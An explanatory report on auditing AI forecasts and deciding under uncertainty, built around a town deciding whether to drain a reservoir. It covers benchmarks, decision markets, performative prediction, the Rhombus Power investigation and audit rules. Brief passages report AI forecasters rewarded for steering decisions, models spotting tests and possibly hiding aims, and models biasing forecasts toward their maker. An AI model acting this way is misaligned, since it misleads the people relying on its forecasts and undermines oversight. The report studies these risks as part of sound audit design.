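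Li and colleagues estimate that chance differences between reruns limit the best achievable score on this test to 0.39, but these differences cannot explain scores below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when it had a manual of the game's rules and regularities, along with other tools. For the town, the equivalent would be giving its forecaster an engineer's account of how such dams fail.

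Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at predicting effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as a civilisation's military strength, but scored −0.25 on the size of effects and did worse than most at predicting their direction. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster but may suddenly collapse.

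Overestimating effects could mislead the town if it had a cheaper option, such as lowering the water by a few metres at a cost of 0.5 units. This would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of failure by more than 1 percentage point. If the true reduction were 0.6 points and the system estimated 1.2, the town would pay for a measure that was not worth its cost.

AI systems have done much better at predicting the results of economic studies, most of them randomised trials. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting no effect would have given 0.040, and predicting the average effect in the other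 papers 0.035. The models' stated ranges were also about the right width.

The difference from Freeciv is probably partly due to familiarity. Economists often test variations on treatments that others have already studied, and their plans describe the people and the treatment in detail. This is encouraging for an institution considering a training programme or a cash grant. It is weaker evidence about dams, because the studies measured average effects on fairly common outcomes, and no trial has measured how draining reservoirs affects the rate of dam failures.

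### Why rewarding honesty can require a lottery

In a decision market, forecasters predict the result of each option, and a decision maker uses the predictions to choose one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, explains that only the predictions for the chosen option can be scored, so a forecaster can profit more if one option is chosen than if another is.

Suppose the town has to choose between two ways of repairing the dam and will pick the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The forecaster believes that repair A has a 50% chance of succeeding and repair B a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports this, the town picks A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the town picks B, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast for A leads the town to choose the worse repair, and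 nobody will test that forecast because only B, whose forecast is correct, is carried out. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts this example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that when the decision follows the forecasts, no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about the options not taken.

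Chen and colleagues' solution is to choose by lottery. Every option keeps some chance of being chosen, and the forecaster's score is divided by that chance. If the town picks the repair with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, it multiplies the score by about 1.05 in the first case and by 20 in the second. The chances then cancel out:

expected score = 0.95 × (score for the favoured repair ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (score for the other ÷ 0.05)

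This is the sum of the two scores, as if the town had carried out both repairs and scored both forecasts. An honest forecaster now expects 0.25 for A plus 0.19 for B, or 0.44. Reporting 20% for A adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected score for A, which raises the total to 0.53. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters do not need to know each option's exact chance of being chosen, provided they trust that every option has some chance. The disadvantage is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats as an inefficiency to avoid.

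At a 4% risk of dam failure, leaving the reservoir full has an expected loss 1 unit higher than draining it, so a lottery with a 5% chance of leaving it full would add only 0.05 units to the expected loss. But 95% of the time, the town would drain the reservoir and learn nothing about whether the 4% estimate was right. The other 5% of the time, it would see one outcome, and the dam would almost certainly survive whether the true chance of failure was 4% or 1%.

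A lottery would test the forecasts adequately only if many towns took part. Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from 2% takes more than 400 full reservoirs. If the lottery left only 5% of reservoirs full, getting even 400 would require 8,000 dams with a forecast 4% chance of failure. About 16 of the 400 dams with full reservoirs would fail if the forecasts were right.

Officials would also have to accept the result of the draw. If it required them to leave people living below a dam they believed to be dangerous, they would probably overrule it, and a forecaster who expected that would have no reason to be honest. Reducing the chance of the worse option to 0.1% would make the draw easier to accept, but the multiplier would rise to 1,000. A vendor who gave a 4% chance of failure would then receive a Brier score of 920 instead of 0.92 if the dam failed, and few companies would sign a contract with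 penalties that large. For some decisions, such as starting a war, any lottery would be unacceptable.

The town could instead pay the vendor according to the outcome. In a later article, Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder consider asking a single expert to recommend an action and setting the payments so that the expert's interests match the decision-maker's. For example, the vendor could lose $1,000 if the town drains the reservoir and $50,000 if the dam fails. A vendor who believed the chance of failure was 4% would then want the town to drain it. But reporting 3% or 30% would lead to the same decision and the same payment, so the town would get an honest recommendation but could not rely on the reported probability.

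Boeken and colleagues show that a bonus for accuracy can fix this for the option taken, as long as the bonus is too small to change the recommendation. If the town drains the reservoir, though, the bonus rewards accuracy only about what happens to the dam when the reservoir is empty.

The same incentives could arise when developers train an AI forecaster by rewarding good scores. Training it on past questions avoids the problem, because its forecasts cannot affect outcomes that have already happened. But if developers later train it on decisions its forecasts influenced, they may reward it for steering people towards options with predictable results.

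### Forecasts that are accurate and harmful

Sometimes no single forecast can be correct. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so the forecast is wrong either way. Forecasting each option separately solves this problem, with many cases predicted without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts remain correct whatever the policymakers do, provided the forecasts affect cases only through their decision. However, only the forecast for the policy they choose can be checked.

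In other cases more than one forecast can be correct, and one may do much more harm than another. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing if its owner maintains it and a 10% chance if not. If an AI forecaster publishes 1%, banks keep lending to the owner, maintenance continues, and the forecast is correct. If it publishes 10%, banks stop lending, maintenance stops, and that forecast is correct too. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated across many such dams, so an auditor who looked only at calibration would have no reason to prefer the first, even though the second would add 4.5 units of expected loss per dam.

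Ordinary scoring can also reward a forecaster for publishing a false number. Suppose the dam's owner spends more on repairs when the forecast is higher, so that the chance of failure becomes 8% minus the forecast. The only correct forecast is 4%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.0384 (lower is better). If the forecaster publishes 8%, the owner repairs everything, the chance of failure falls to zero and the score is 0.0064. The exaggeration makes the dam safer, but it earns a better score because it makes the outcome more predictable. A false forecast that made failure certain could improve the score in the same way.

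The expected Brier score has two parts, where *f* is the forecast and *p* is the chance of the event once people have reacted to the forecast:

expected score = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

An ordinary forecast can change only the first part, but a self-affecting forecast also changes *p*, so it can lower the second part too. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied the conditions under which a forecast that changes its own outcome can still be correct. Boeken and colleagues extend that work to conditional forecasts and prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general keep forecasters honest when the forecasts influence which option people choose. They propose scoring only the first part, which restores the incentive to be accurate about the options people take. The scorer can't estimate that part for the town, though, because the estimate requires at least two outcomes for each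 option people took, and the town has only one dam.

Suppose an AI system warns about dams with heavy seepage, the owners repair them, and none fails. If the developer retrains the system on these records without including the repairs, it will learn that dams with heavy seepage are safe and stop warning about them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a system performatively stable if retraining it on data its own forecasts helped create would leave it unchanged. They call it performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once its effect on events is counted. A stable system is not necessarily optimal, and even an optimal one may be harmful, because low error doesn't guarantee a good result for the people below the dam.

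### Evidence from other cases

The town may be able to learn from similar dams whose owners received the same forecast and did not drain, but those owners may have had a good reason not to. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 dams a 4% chance of failing, when the half on sound rock have a 2% chance and the other half have a 6% chance. If the owners know which dams are which and drain the more dangerous half, about 2% of the remaining dams will fail. The forecast will look twice as high as it should have been, although it was right on average across all 1,000 dams.

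The comparison is fairer if the owners chose differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A town with no other source of water might lose 3 units by draining, which would raise its threshold to 6%. It would then leave a dam with a 4% forecast full even if it fully believed the forecast. A few hundred such dams would be good evidence about whether the 4% is accurate, but this dam might not resemble them, and results from elsewhere can be a rough guide. When Vivalt combined earlier studies of the same kind of development programme to predict the result of one more study, the average error was 0.17 standard deviations. The average error for GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of newer studies was 0.098, but the two sets of studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

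Small randomized trials keep owners' reasons for repairing a dam from biasing the comparison. If an agency can afford to repair only 50 of 100 leaking dams this year, it can choose them by lot. Half would have to wait anyway, so this lottery is much easier to defend than one that deliberately leaves a dangerous reservoir full. After a year the agency can compare seepage in the two groups with what the AI forecaster predicted. It will learn almost nothing about failures, because if each dam has a 4% chance of failing over ten years, we would expect only 0.2 failures among 50 dams in one year. A trial that repairs 50 dams also cannot show what would happen if every owner in the country wanted the same repair crews.

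With a simulation, the town can compare both choices. Li and colleagues did this when they tested AI advice in Freeciv. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a tax increase to pay for defences, but the threat never materialised and the tax slowed research. The researchers could compare the results because they ran both the original plan and the one with the advice. A town that drains its reservoir never sees what would have happened otherwise. An engineer could simulate the dam with the reservoir full and empty, but that would verify the forecast only as far as the model of the dam is accurate, and the model may leave out the weakness that would cause a failure.

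The town could also ask the AI forecaster to predict effects that will appear before the final outcome. For example, it might predict that lowering the water by three metres will halve the seepage within two months. Engineers can check this and let the reservoir refill if the prediction is wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests, models that were better at predicting intermediate steps also tended to be better at predicting the effects of changes. In 5–10% of cases, a model's final answer beat a simple trend forecast but its intermediate predictions did not, so checking only the final answer would have missed those errors. If the seepage falls as predicted, the town has evidence that the system correctly models how water moves through the dam, but it still does not know how often dams with that much seepage fail.

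## Who should audit a forecast and what they need to see

Federal News Network interviewed Kyle Rempfer, a reporter at the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), in November 2026 for *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands*. Rempfer had identified the company as Rhombus Power, the vendor that claimed about 25,000 correct predictions in 2023, in his investigation *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, which POGO published on 29 October 2026.

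Rhombus said its platform had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the China–India border, often weeks ahead. Its best-known claim is about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, said the platform forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day", and told Ukraine's defence minister that the forecast was accurate to within 12 hours. In The New Republic's version, the company was 80% certain and right to within a day.

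POGO reviewed emails and military assessments and heard from former employees and officials. It concluded that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised. Military officials warned the company's staff several times to stop going around official contracting channels. Staff at one or more commands believed that Rhombus was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures. In a lawsuit, a former vice president accused the company of mishandling classified information to exaggerate what its products could do. A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated the allegations and found no evidence to support them.

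These records are better evidence about the company's conduct than about its accuracy, because customers' satisfaction may depend on luck or on things other than the quality of the forecasts. A complete list of dated forecasts would be better evidence of accuracy. For Ukraine, an auditor would need the original forecast, its probability, and every other invasion date the system had produced. The auditor could then compare the forecast with US officials' public warnings before the attack.

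### Runs that nobody reports

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, people online said the chatbot Grok had predicted the date. Dhanam's *AI for war forecast* explains that three days earlier, The Jerusalem Post had asked four AI systems to name a single day for a US strike and had repeatedly pressed each to narrow its answer. If an attack was certain within two weeks and every day was equally likely, four systems naming four different days would have a 29% chance of including the right one. Readers who heard only about Grok could not account for the chance that one of the four would be right by luck.

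An official can do the same thing on purpose. Suppose the AI forecaster's runs for the dam follow a bell curve with an average of 4% and a standard deviation of two percentage points. An official who opposes draining the reservoir and runs the system ten times would have an 82% chance of getting at least one forecast below the 2% threshold. The lowest of the ten would average about 0.9%. If the official reported only that run, the town would receive a genuine forecast from an unaltered system and still make the wrong decision. The official could also get more chances by rewording the question, and each wording may look reasonable by itself.

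The auditor should get the list of runs from the vendor's logs, not from the official. If there are no logs, the auditor can run the system 19 more times with the same version, prompt and documents. If the reported forecast is lower than all 19, the auditor should be suspicious, because an honestly chosen run would be the lowest of 20 only 5% of the time. This check is impossible once the vendor has retired that version.

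### Audit rules in banking, intelligence and medicine

Banks, intelligence agencies and drug companies already have rules for checking judgments that decision-makers cannot easily check themselves. The table compares the US rules.

| Field | Who checks | How independent they are | What brings more scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Experts inside or outside the bank; internal auditors check the process | Independent enough to be objective, but they may work for the bank | The model affects more money or serves an important purpose, such as meeting regulations |
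| Intelligence | Reviewers in each agency and an official under the Director of National Intelligence | The official may not help produce the reports, but works for the government that uses them | Judgments are very uncertain, or an unlikely event could have severe effects |
| Medicine | The drug company, then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The company assesses its own model, but the FDA can refuse to approve the drug | The model has more influence on a decision, or a wrong decision would do more harm |

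In 2011, US bank regulators issued guidance that the people validating a model should generally have no stake in whether it passed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "effective challenge" from people with enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. The regulators now put more weight on how rigorous the review is than on which department does it.

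Banks normally validate a model before they use it. They examine its design and assumptions, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it while it is in use. Banking guidance applies these principles to vendors' models too, even if their code is secret. It also warns that one fault can affect several models that share data or assumptions. A dam regulator should worry about this too if a single AI system rates every dam in the country.

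The bank guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for not following it. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), so it would not cover a forecaster built on a language model. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such systems.

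Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015, amended 2022) requires US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, Congress required that the official who reviews finished reports take no part in producing them. An analyst who relied on a vendor's forecast would have to describe how credible it was, but a military command that buys forecasts directly might act on them without asking an analyst. The directive's probability terms would not help the town either, since "almost no chance" covers everything from 1% to 5%.

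The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026) still described it in October as a nonbinding draft. Under the draft, the drug company states the question, defines what the model will be used for and rates the risk. It then plans the tests, runs them, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. IntuitionLabs adds that companies can discuss with the FDA whether and when to submit their assessments.

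In one of the FDA's examples, patients take a drug with a potentially fatal side effect, and a model's output determines which of them can go home and which stay in hospital for monitoring. The risk is high because the decision is based on the model alone and an error could kill someone. By the same reasoning, a 4% forecast needs far more checking if it is the town's only evidence than if it supplements a recent inspection.

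American medicine is weaker at checking AI after approval. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices. The documents for only 62 (9%) included a study designed to follow the device's performance in use. Such monitoring would come too late for the dam, because the reservoir would be empty before anyone found a fault. The town's auditor therefore needs the power to stop the draining as well as to criticise the forecast.

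### Inner workings or performance

Konrad and colleagues argue that auditors should judge an AI system mainly by its performance in a particular use, not by whether they can explain its inner workings. When hospitals let surgeons operate, they rely on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence, not on a theory of how surgeons' brains reach decisions. Konrad and colleagues propose six comparable conditions for AI, and strength on one cannot make up for failing another. An institution should approve the system for a specific use, be able to check its output independently, monitor it, name someone accountable, let affected people challenge it, and be able to withdraw it.

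A system may behave differently when it recognises a test. In one experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Good test results might therefore not reveal a model's hidden aim, if it had one. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internal activity may be the most direct way to find one.

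They reply that understanding a fault does not mean being able to fix it. In a clinical study, researchers could find signs of a hazard in a model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than its answers reflected the hazard. That is a good argument against relying on inspection to correct a model. But an auditor doesn't have to correct the dam forecast, and could reject it if the system's internal activity showed signs of a danger that its answer left out.

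The comparison with surgeons also depends on having outcomes to examine. A surgeon may have done hundreds of similar operations, while the AI forecaster has made no ten-year dam forecasts whose outcomes are known. Konrad and colleagues would not let an AI system decide alone in such a case, though it could still advise a named person. The town needs to understand the dam more than the model's billions of parameters. An engineer should be able to explain how the seepage or the size of the spillway could produce a 4% risk. Inspecting the model's internals is worth the extra expense mainly if the auditor suspects someone trained it to favour a particular answer.

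### Vendors, officials and AI companies with a stake

A vendor benefits from a favourable audit. According to emails that POGO reviewed, Roy asked Michèle Flournoy, a former Obama administration official who advised Rhombus, to speak to the commander of US Special Operations Command about funding. Flournoy said publicly in 2023 that Rhombus was helping to warn US authorities about movements of nuclear weapons. An auditor cannot treat an adviser's praise as independent evidence, even if it is sincere and correct.

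Buyers may not be equipped to do the checking themselves. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the US defence department lacks the capacity to verify what its AI vendors deliver. Independent assessment of companies' claims has long been a core requirement for military systems, as the researcher Heidy Khlaaf points out in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The Brennan Center reports that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake.

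An auditor paid by the vendor can also have a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor passes 95% of sound forecasts and 20% of unsound ones. A sound forecast is then almost five times as likely to pass as an unsound one. If the auditor wants more work from the vendor and passes 80% of unsound forecasts, a sound forecast is only 1.2 times as likely to pass, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the forecast is sound. The town or a dam safety regulator should choose and pay the auditor, and the fee should not depend on the result.

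Instead of changing the forecast, an official who has already promised to save the reservoir can also raise the threshold by lowering the estimated loss from a failure. To prevent this, the town should record its cost estimates and threshold before it sees any forecast. Senior experts may try to avoid giving numbers at all. Philip Tetlock, quoted by Harvard Kennedy School, explains that "the best they can do is tie", because they risk losing status if they are wrong.

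An AI system may favour the company that trained it. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested this by telling models that someone was considering an investment in one of six AI companies, then asking for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The choice of company should not affect the chance of a general collapse. But three of Anthropic's Claude models gave a chance that was, on average, 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of the other five. Two OpenAI models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a chance about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

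*Value Leakage* used only three wordings of the question, and a reader commented on the Alignment Forum post about it that the result might not hold for others. The reader also noted that Claude's estimates were about as low for Google as for Anthropic, and that Gemini gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic. Loyalty to the maker is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

Tests on other tasks have had mixed results. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models treat their own makers more favourably than other companies in news controversies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is impartial, xAI's models scored 0.15. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) found that models ranked their own companies' products 0.2 places higher than benchmark results justified. But in *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents did not rate their own company's code more favourably.

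A bias of this size might not change the town's decision. If Claude's largest shift took a forecast from 40% to 33.5%, it would cut the odds by about a quarter. The same cut would lower the dam forecast from 4% to 3.1%, which is still above the threshold. The maker of a language model has no obvious stake in one dam, although the vendor might have a contract with the dam's owner. The auditor can check for bias by changing only the owner's name in the prompt, or by adding that the mayor hopes to keep the reservoir, and running each version several times in fresh sessions.

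### People who defer to the system

Even a disinterested reviewer may trust an AI system too much. Konrad and colleagues describe a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks. But on one complex task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who did not. They also cite research in which training a model on human feedback made its wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

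Errors can have serious consequences when people must act quickly. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. The report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

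A town that requires an engineer to approve the forecast should find out whether the engineer would ever reject one. It could give the engineer twenty practice files and plant a serious mistake in ten of them, such as an inspection report for a different dam. The other ten should be sound, because an engineer who distrusts machines might reject everything. If the engineer approves nearly all the sound files and catches eight of the ten mistakes, their approval is useful evidence that a forecast is sound. An engineer who catches only two is no better a check than an auditor who wants more work from the vendor.

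### An audit file for the dam

The town should give the auditor a file with ten items before the council votes. The invented details show what each might contain.

1. **The question, the costs and the threshold**, with the date when the town fixed them. The town counts an emergency release that floods its streets as a failure. It set the 2% threshold a week before the first forecast.
2. **The exact system**, including its version, settings, search tools and underlying language model. The vendor agrees to keep that version running until the audit ends.
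3. **Every run and every prompt, including the discarded ones**, from the vendor's logs. The town tried three wordings ten times each, and the averages were 4%, 4.3% and 1.6%. An official discarded the third wording because it left out emergency releases. That was a good reason, but the auditor could not have judged it without seeing the runs.
4. **Saved copies of what the system read**, and a list of important documents it did not have. The operator's seepage measurements are on that list, so the auditor requests them and asks for new runs.
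5. **Every step from the individual runs to the published 4%**, including averages, corrections and human edits. If a formula turned 13.8% into 4%, the vendor has to show why it suits dam failures.
6. **All the vendor's settled forecasts of rare events**, with a comparison against a simple baseline. The vendor has no settled ten-year forecasts for dams, and it says so instead of offering a leaderboard rank.
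7. **The results of the auditor's own tests.** Without the latest inspection report, the forecast falls to 1.5%, so an engineer checks that report first. Changing the owner's name makes no difference.
8. **Two dam engineers' estimates**, which they wrote down before seeing the AI's forecast, followed by their objections and the vendor's answers. One engineer estimated 3% and the other 0.8%, and they disagree about whether the seepage is getting worse.
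9. **Everyone's interests**, including who paid for the forecast and the audit. The vendor also sells monitoring equipment to the dam's owner, so the auditor does not rely on the vendor's account of the seepage.
10. **The name of the person who will decide, and of anyone who can stop the draining.** UNU's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* recommends asking who can override an AI system and how people record its errors. Here the mayor decides, but the dam safety regulator can halt the draining until the operator hands over the seepage measurements.

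## How to decide when a forecast cannot be verified

After the audit, the town may still have a 4% forecast that nobody can verify and two engineers who disagree about it. The council still has to choose, because doing nothing leaves the reservoir full. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues, people in that position have to use the probabilities they have, even if these are imprecise, disputed and based on expert judgment.

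Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases. They differ in what the town must know to use them, and they can lead to opposite decisions about the same dam.

### Allowing for an unsound analysis

A forecast gives the chance of an event if the analysis behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a decision-maker should also allow for the chance that it is not:

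overall chance = (chance if sound × probability of soundness) + (chance if unsound × probability of unsoundness)

Suppose a vendor reports a 0.1% chance that a dam will fail, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is unsound, in which case the chance of failure would be 5%. The overall chance of failure is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. Most of that comes from the possible flaw in the analysis, so even if the vendor had reported zero, the overall chance would be 0.25%.

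The effect is much larger for tiny probabilities. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about one in a million.

One in a thousand is probably an optimistic figure for serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe how physicists calculated the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth by creating a dangerous form of matter. The physicists put it below two in a billion per year. Their calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step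 would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The two researchers corrected for this and got an even lower estimate of the risk.

An auditor can estimate the chance of a flaw by considering the theory, the model and the calculations separately. For the dam, the theory describes how water wears away earth, the model applies it to this dam, and the calculations include any formula that adjusted the final number. If these have a 99%, 97% and 99% chance of being adequate, the whole analysis has a 95% chance of being sound.

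Allowing for a possible flaw hardly changes the town's forecast. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk rises from 4% to 4.05%. A possible flaw matters more when the forecast is below the 2% threshold for draining, because it could change the decision. If the vendor had forecast 1% and the chance of a flaw was 20%, a 6% risk in the flawed case would be enough to raise the overall risk to 2%.

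Nobody knows how likely the dam is to fail if the analysis is unsound. The town's earlier estimate of about 1.3% is a reasonable substitute. On that assumption, allowing for error lowers the 4% forecast, but the town should still drain unless it thinks the forecast is more than 74% likely to be unsound. Ord and colleagues accept that allowing for error can raise or lower an estimate, but they point out that when a reported risk is extremely low, almost any alternative figure is higher.

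A second analysis helps if its flaws are independent of those in the first. If each has a 5% chance of being unsound, both will be unsound only 0.25% of the time. If both give a risk of 0.1%, the overall risk falls from 0.35% to about 0.11%.

### Waiting to learn more

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that postponing an irreversible decision can be worth more than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that cannot be restored once it is cleared for farming. An owner who waits a year can learn how valuable the forest is and still clear it. Keeping that choice open has value even if the owner does not dislike risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that this value exists only if the owner learns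 something by waiting and is still free to act afterwards.

The dam differs from the forest because waiting is itself dangerous. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, which averages to the forecast 4%, and is spread evenly over the ten years. Draining now costs 1 unit. Alternatively, engineers could study the dam for a year and find out which figure is right. The expected loss then has three parts:

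- During the study, the dam has an average 0.4% chance of failing, which costs 0.4% × 50, or 0.2 units.
- If the risk turns out to be 1%, the town leaves the reservoir full for the other nine years, at an expected loss of 0.9% × 50, or 0.45 units.
- If the risk turns out to be 7%, the town drains the reservoir, at a cost of 1 unit.

The total is 0.2 + ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 1, or about 0.93 units, so waiting a year is slightly better than draining now. If the study takes two years, the total is 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1, or 1.1 units, and the town should drain now. The two options are equal if the study takes about 17 months.

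In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes the value of learning while waiting from the net gain from waiting. If the town waited a year, learned nothing and then drained, its expected loss would be 1.2 units. The one-year study is therefore worth about 0.28 units to a town that is going to wait anyway. But the danger during that year adds 0.2 units to the expected loss, so the net gain from waiting is only about 0.08 units, and the town should not pay more than that for the study. A two-year study is worth slightly more as information, 0.3 units, but the danger while it runs adds 0.4 units to the expected loss.

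This small gain would disappear if a failure meant a loss of 60 units instead of 50. The one-year study would then bring the expected loss to 1.01 units, and draining now would be better. Similarly, a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

The calculation also assumes that the study is always right. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. If it reports the lower figure, the risk is still 1.98%, so the expected loss from leaving the reservoir full is almost as large as the loss from draining it. With a study this accurate, the expected loss from waiting is about 1.2 units, the same as if the town had learned nothing. For a one-year wait to be worthwhile, the study has to be right about 94% of the time, and few studies of a ten-year risk could be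 relied on to be that accurate.

### Choosing from a range of probabilities

The town may have no reason to treat 1% and 7% as equally likely, and may know only that the risk lies somewhere between them. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a worst-case rule for such situations. The decision-maker works out the expected result of each option at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad.

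The worst probability for keeping the reservoir full is 7%, which gives an expected loss of 7% × 50, or 3.5 units. Draining it loses 1 unit whatever the probability, so the town should drain it.

Another rule, associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss from the option that would have been best. Leaving the reservoir full has a maximum regret of 2.5 units (3.5 − 1), which occurs if the risk is 7%. Draining it has a maximum regret of 0.5 units (1 − 0.5), which occurs if the risk is 1%, so the town should again drain.

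The two rules can disagree. If the range were 0.5% to 2.5%, leaving the reservoir full would have a worst-case expected loss of 1.25 units, so the worst-case rule would still favour draining it. But the largest regret would be 0.25 units for leaving it full and 0.75 units for draining it, so the regret rule would favour leaving it full. With only these two options, the worst-case rule favours draining if the top of the range is above 2%, and the regret rule favours draining if the midpoint is above 2%.

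Both rules therefore give whoever sets the range great influence over the decision. Suppose several experts put the risk between 0.5% and 1.9%. Under the worst-case rule, the town should leave the reservoir full. If another expert says 2.1%, the town should drain it, however weak that expert's reasons are.

The rules also leave out what the town knows about how likely each figure in the range is. The town may know enough to decide without the rules. If the risk is either 1% or 7%, draining has the lower expected loss unless the town is more than 83% sure that the risk is 1%. Even if the council cannot agree on exact odds, it may agree that it is not that sure.

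### Matching the range to the stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed that the width of the range should depend on the importance of the decision. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, by Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, applies this approach to groups of scientific models. The decision-maker starts with a precise estimate and places wider and wider ranges around it. A wider range excludes fewer possibilities, so people can be at least as confident that it contains the true figure. The decision-maker also sets how much confidence each level of importance requires, then takes the narrowest range that meets the requirement for the decision at hand and applies a rule such as the worst-case rule to it.

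Roussos, Bradley and Frigg developed the method with hurricane insurance in mind. British regulators require insurers to hold enough money that they would become insolvent at most once in 200 years, but usable records of hurricane frequency cover at most 120 years. Insurers therefore buy forecasts from modelling companies, which usually average the results of many models. The average does not show how far the models disagree, and some insurers who distrust it increase the probability by a factor they choose themselves.

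In a simplified example, ten models give chances between 0.61% and 0.92% that a hurricane will hit Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Their weighted average is 0.72%, which implies a minimum price of $5,720 for a policy that pays $100,000. Doubling the probability for safety raises the price to $6,440. An insurer that requires medium confidence would instead use the top of the range from 0.68% to 0.76%, which gives a price of $5,760. This allows for disagreement among the models without arbitrarily doubling the probability.

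For the dam, the town might have low confidence in exactly 4%, medium confidence in 2.5–5.5% and high confidence only in 1–7%. The whole medium-confidence range is above the threshold, so draining has the lower expected loss at every probability in that range. If the town decides that a choice affecting so many lives requires high confidence, it has to use 1–7%, which extends below the threshold as well as above it, so draining is better at some probabilities and worse at others.

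The town should first ask whether it has time to narrow the range, and whether new evidence could move one end past 2%. A study that narrowed the range to 1.5–6% would improve the forecast but wouldn't help the town decide, because the range would still include 2%. If there is no time, the town can apply the worst-case or regret rule to the full range. Both rules lead to draining here, and the council should record that it had only medium confidence that the risk was above the threshold. The town can also look for an option that does reasonably well at both ends of the range.

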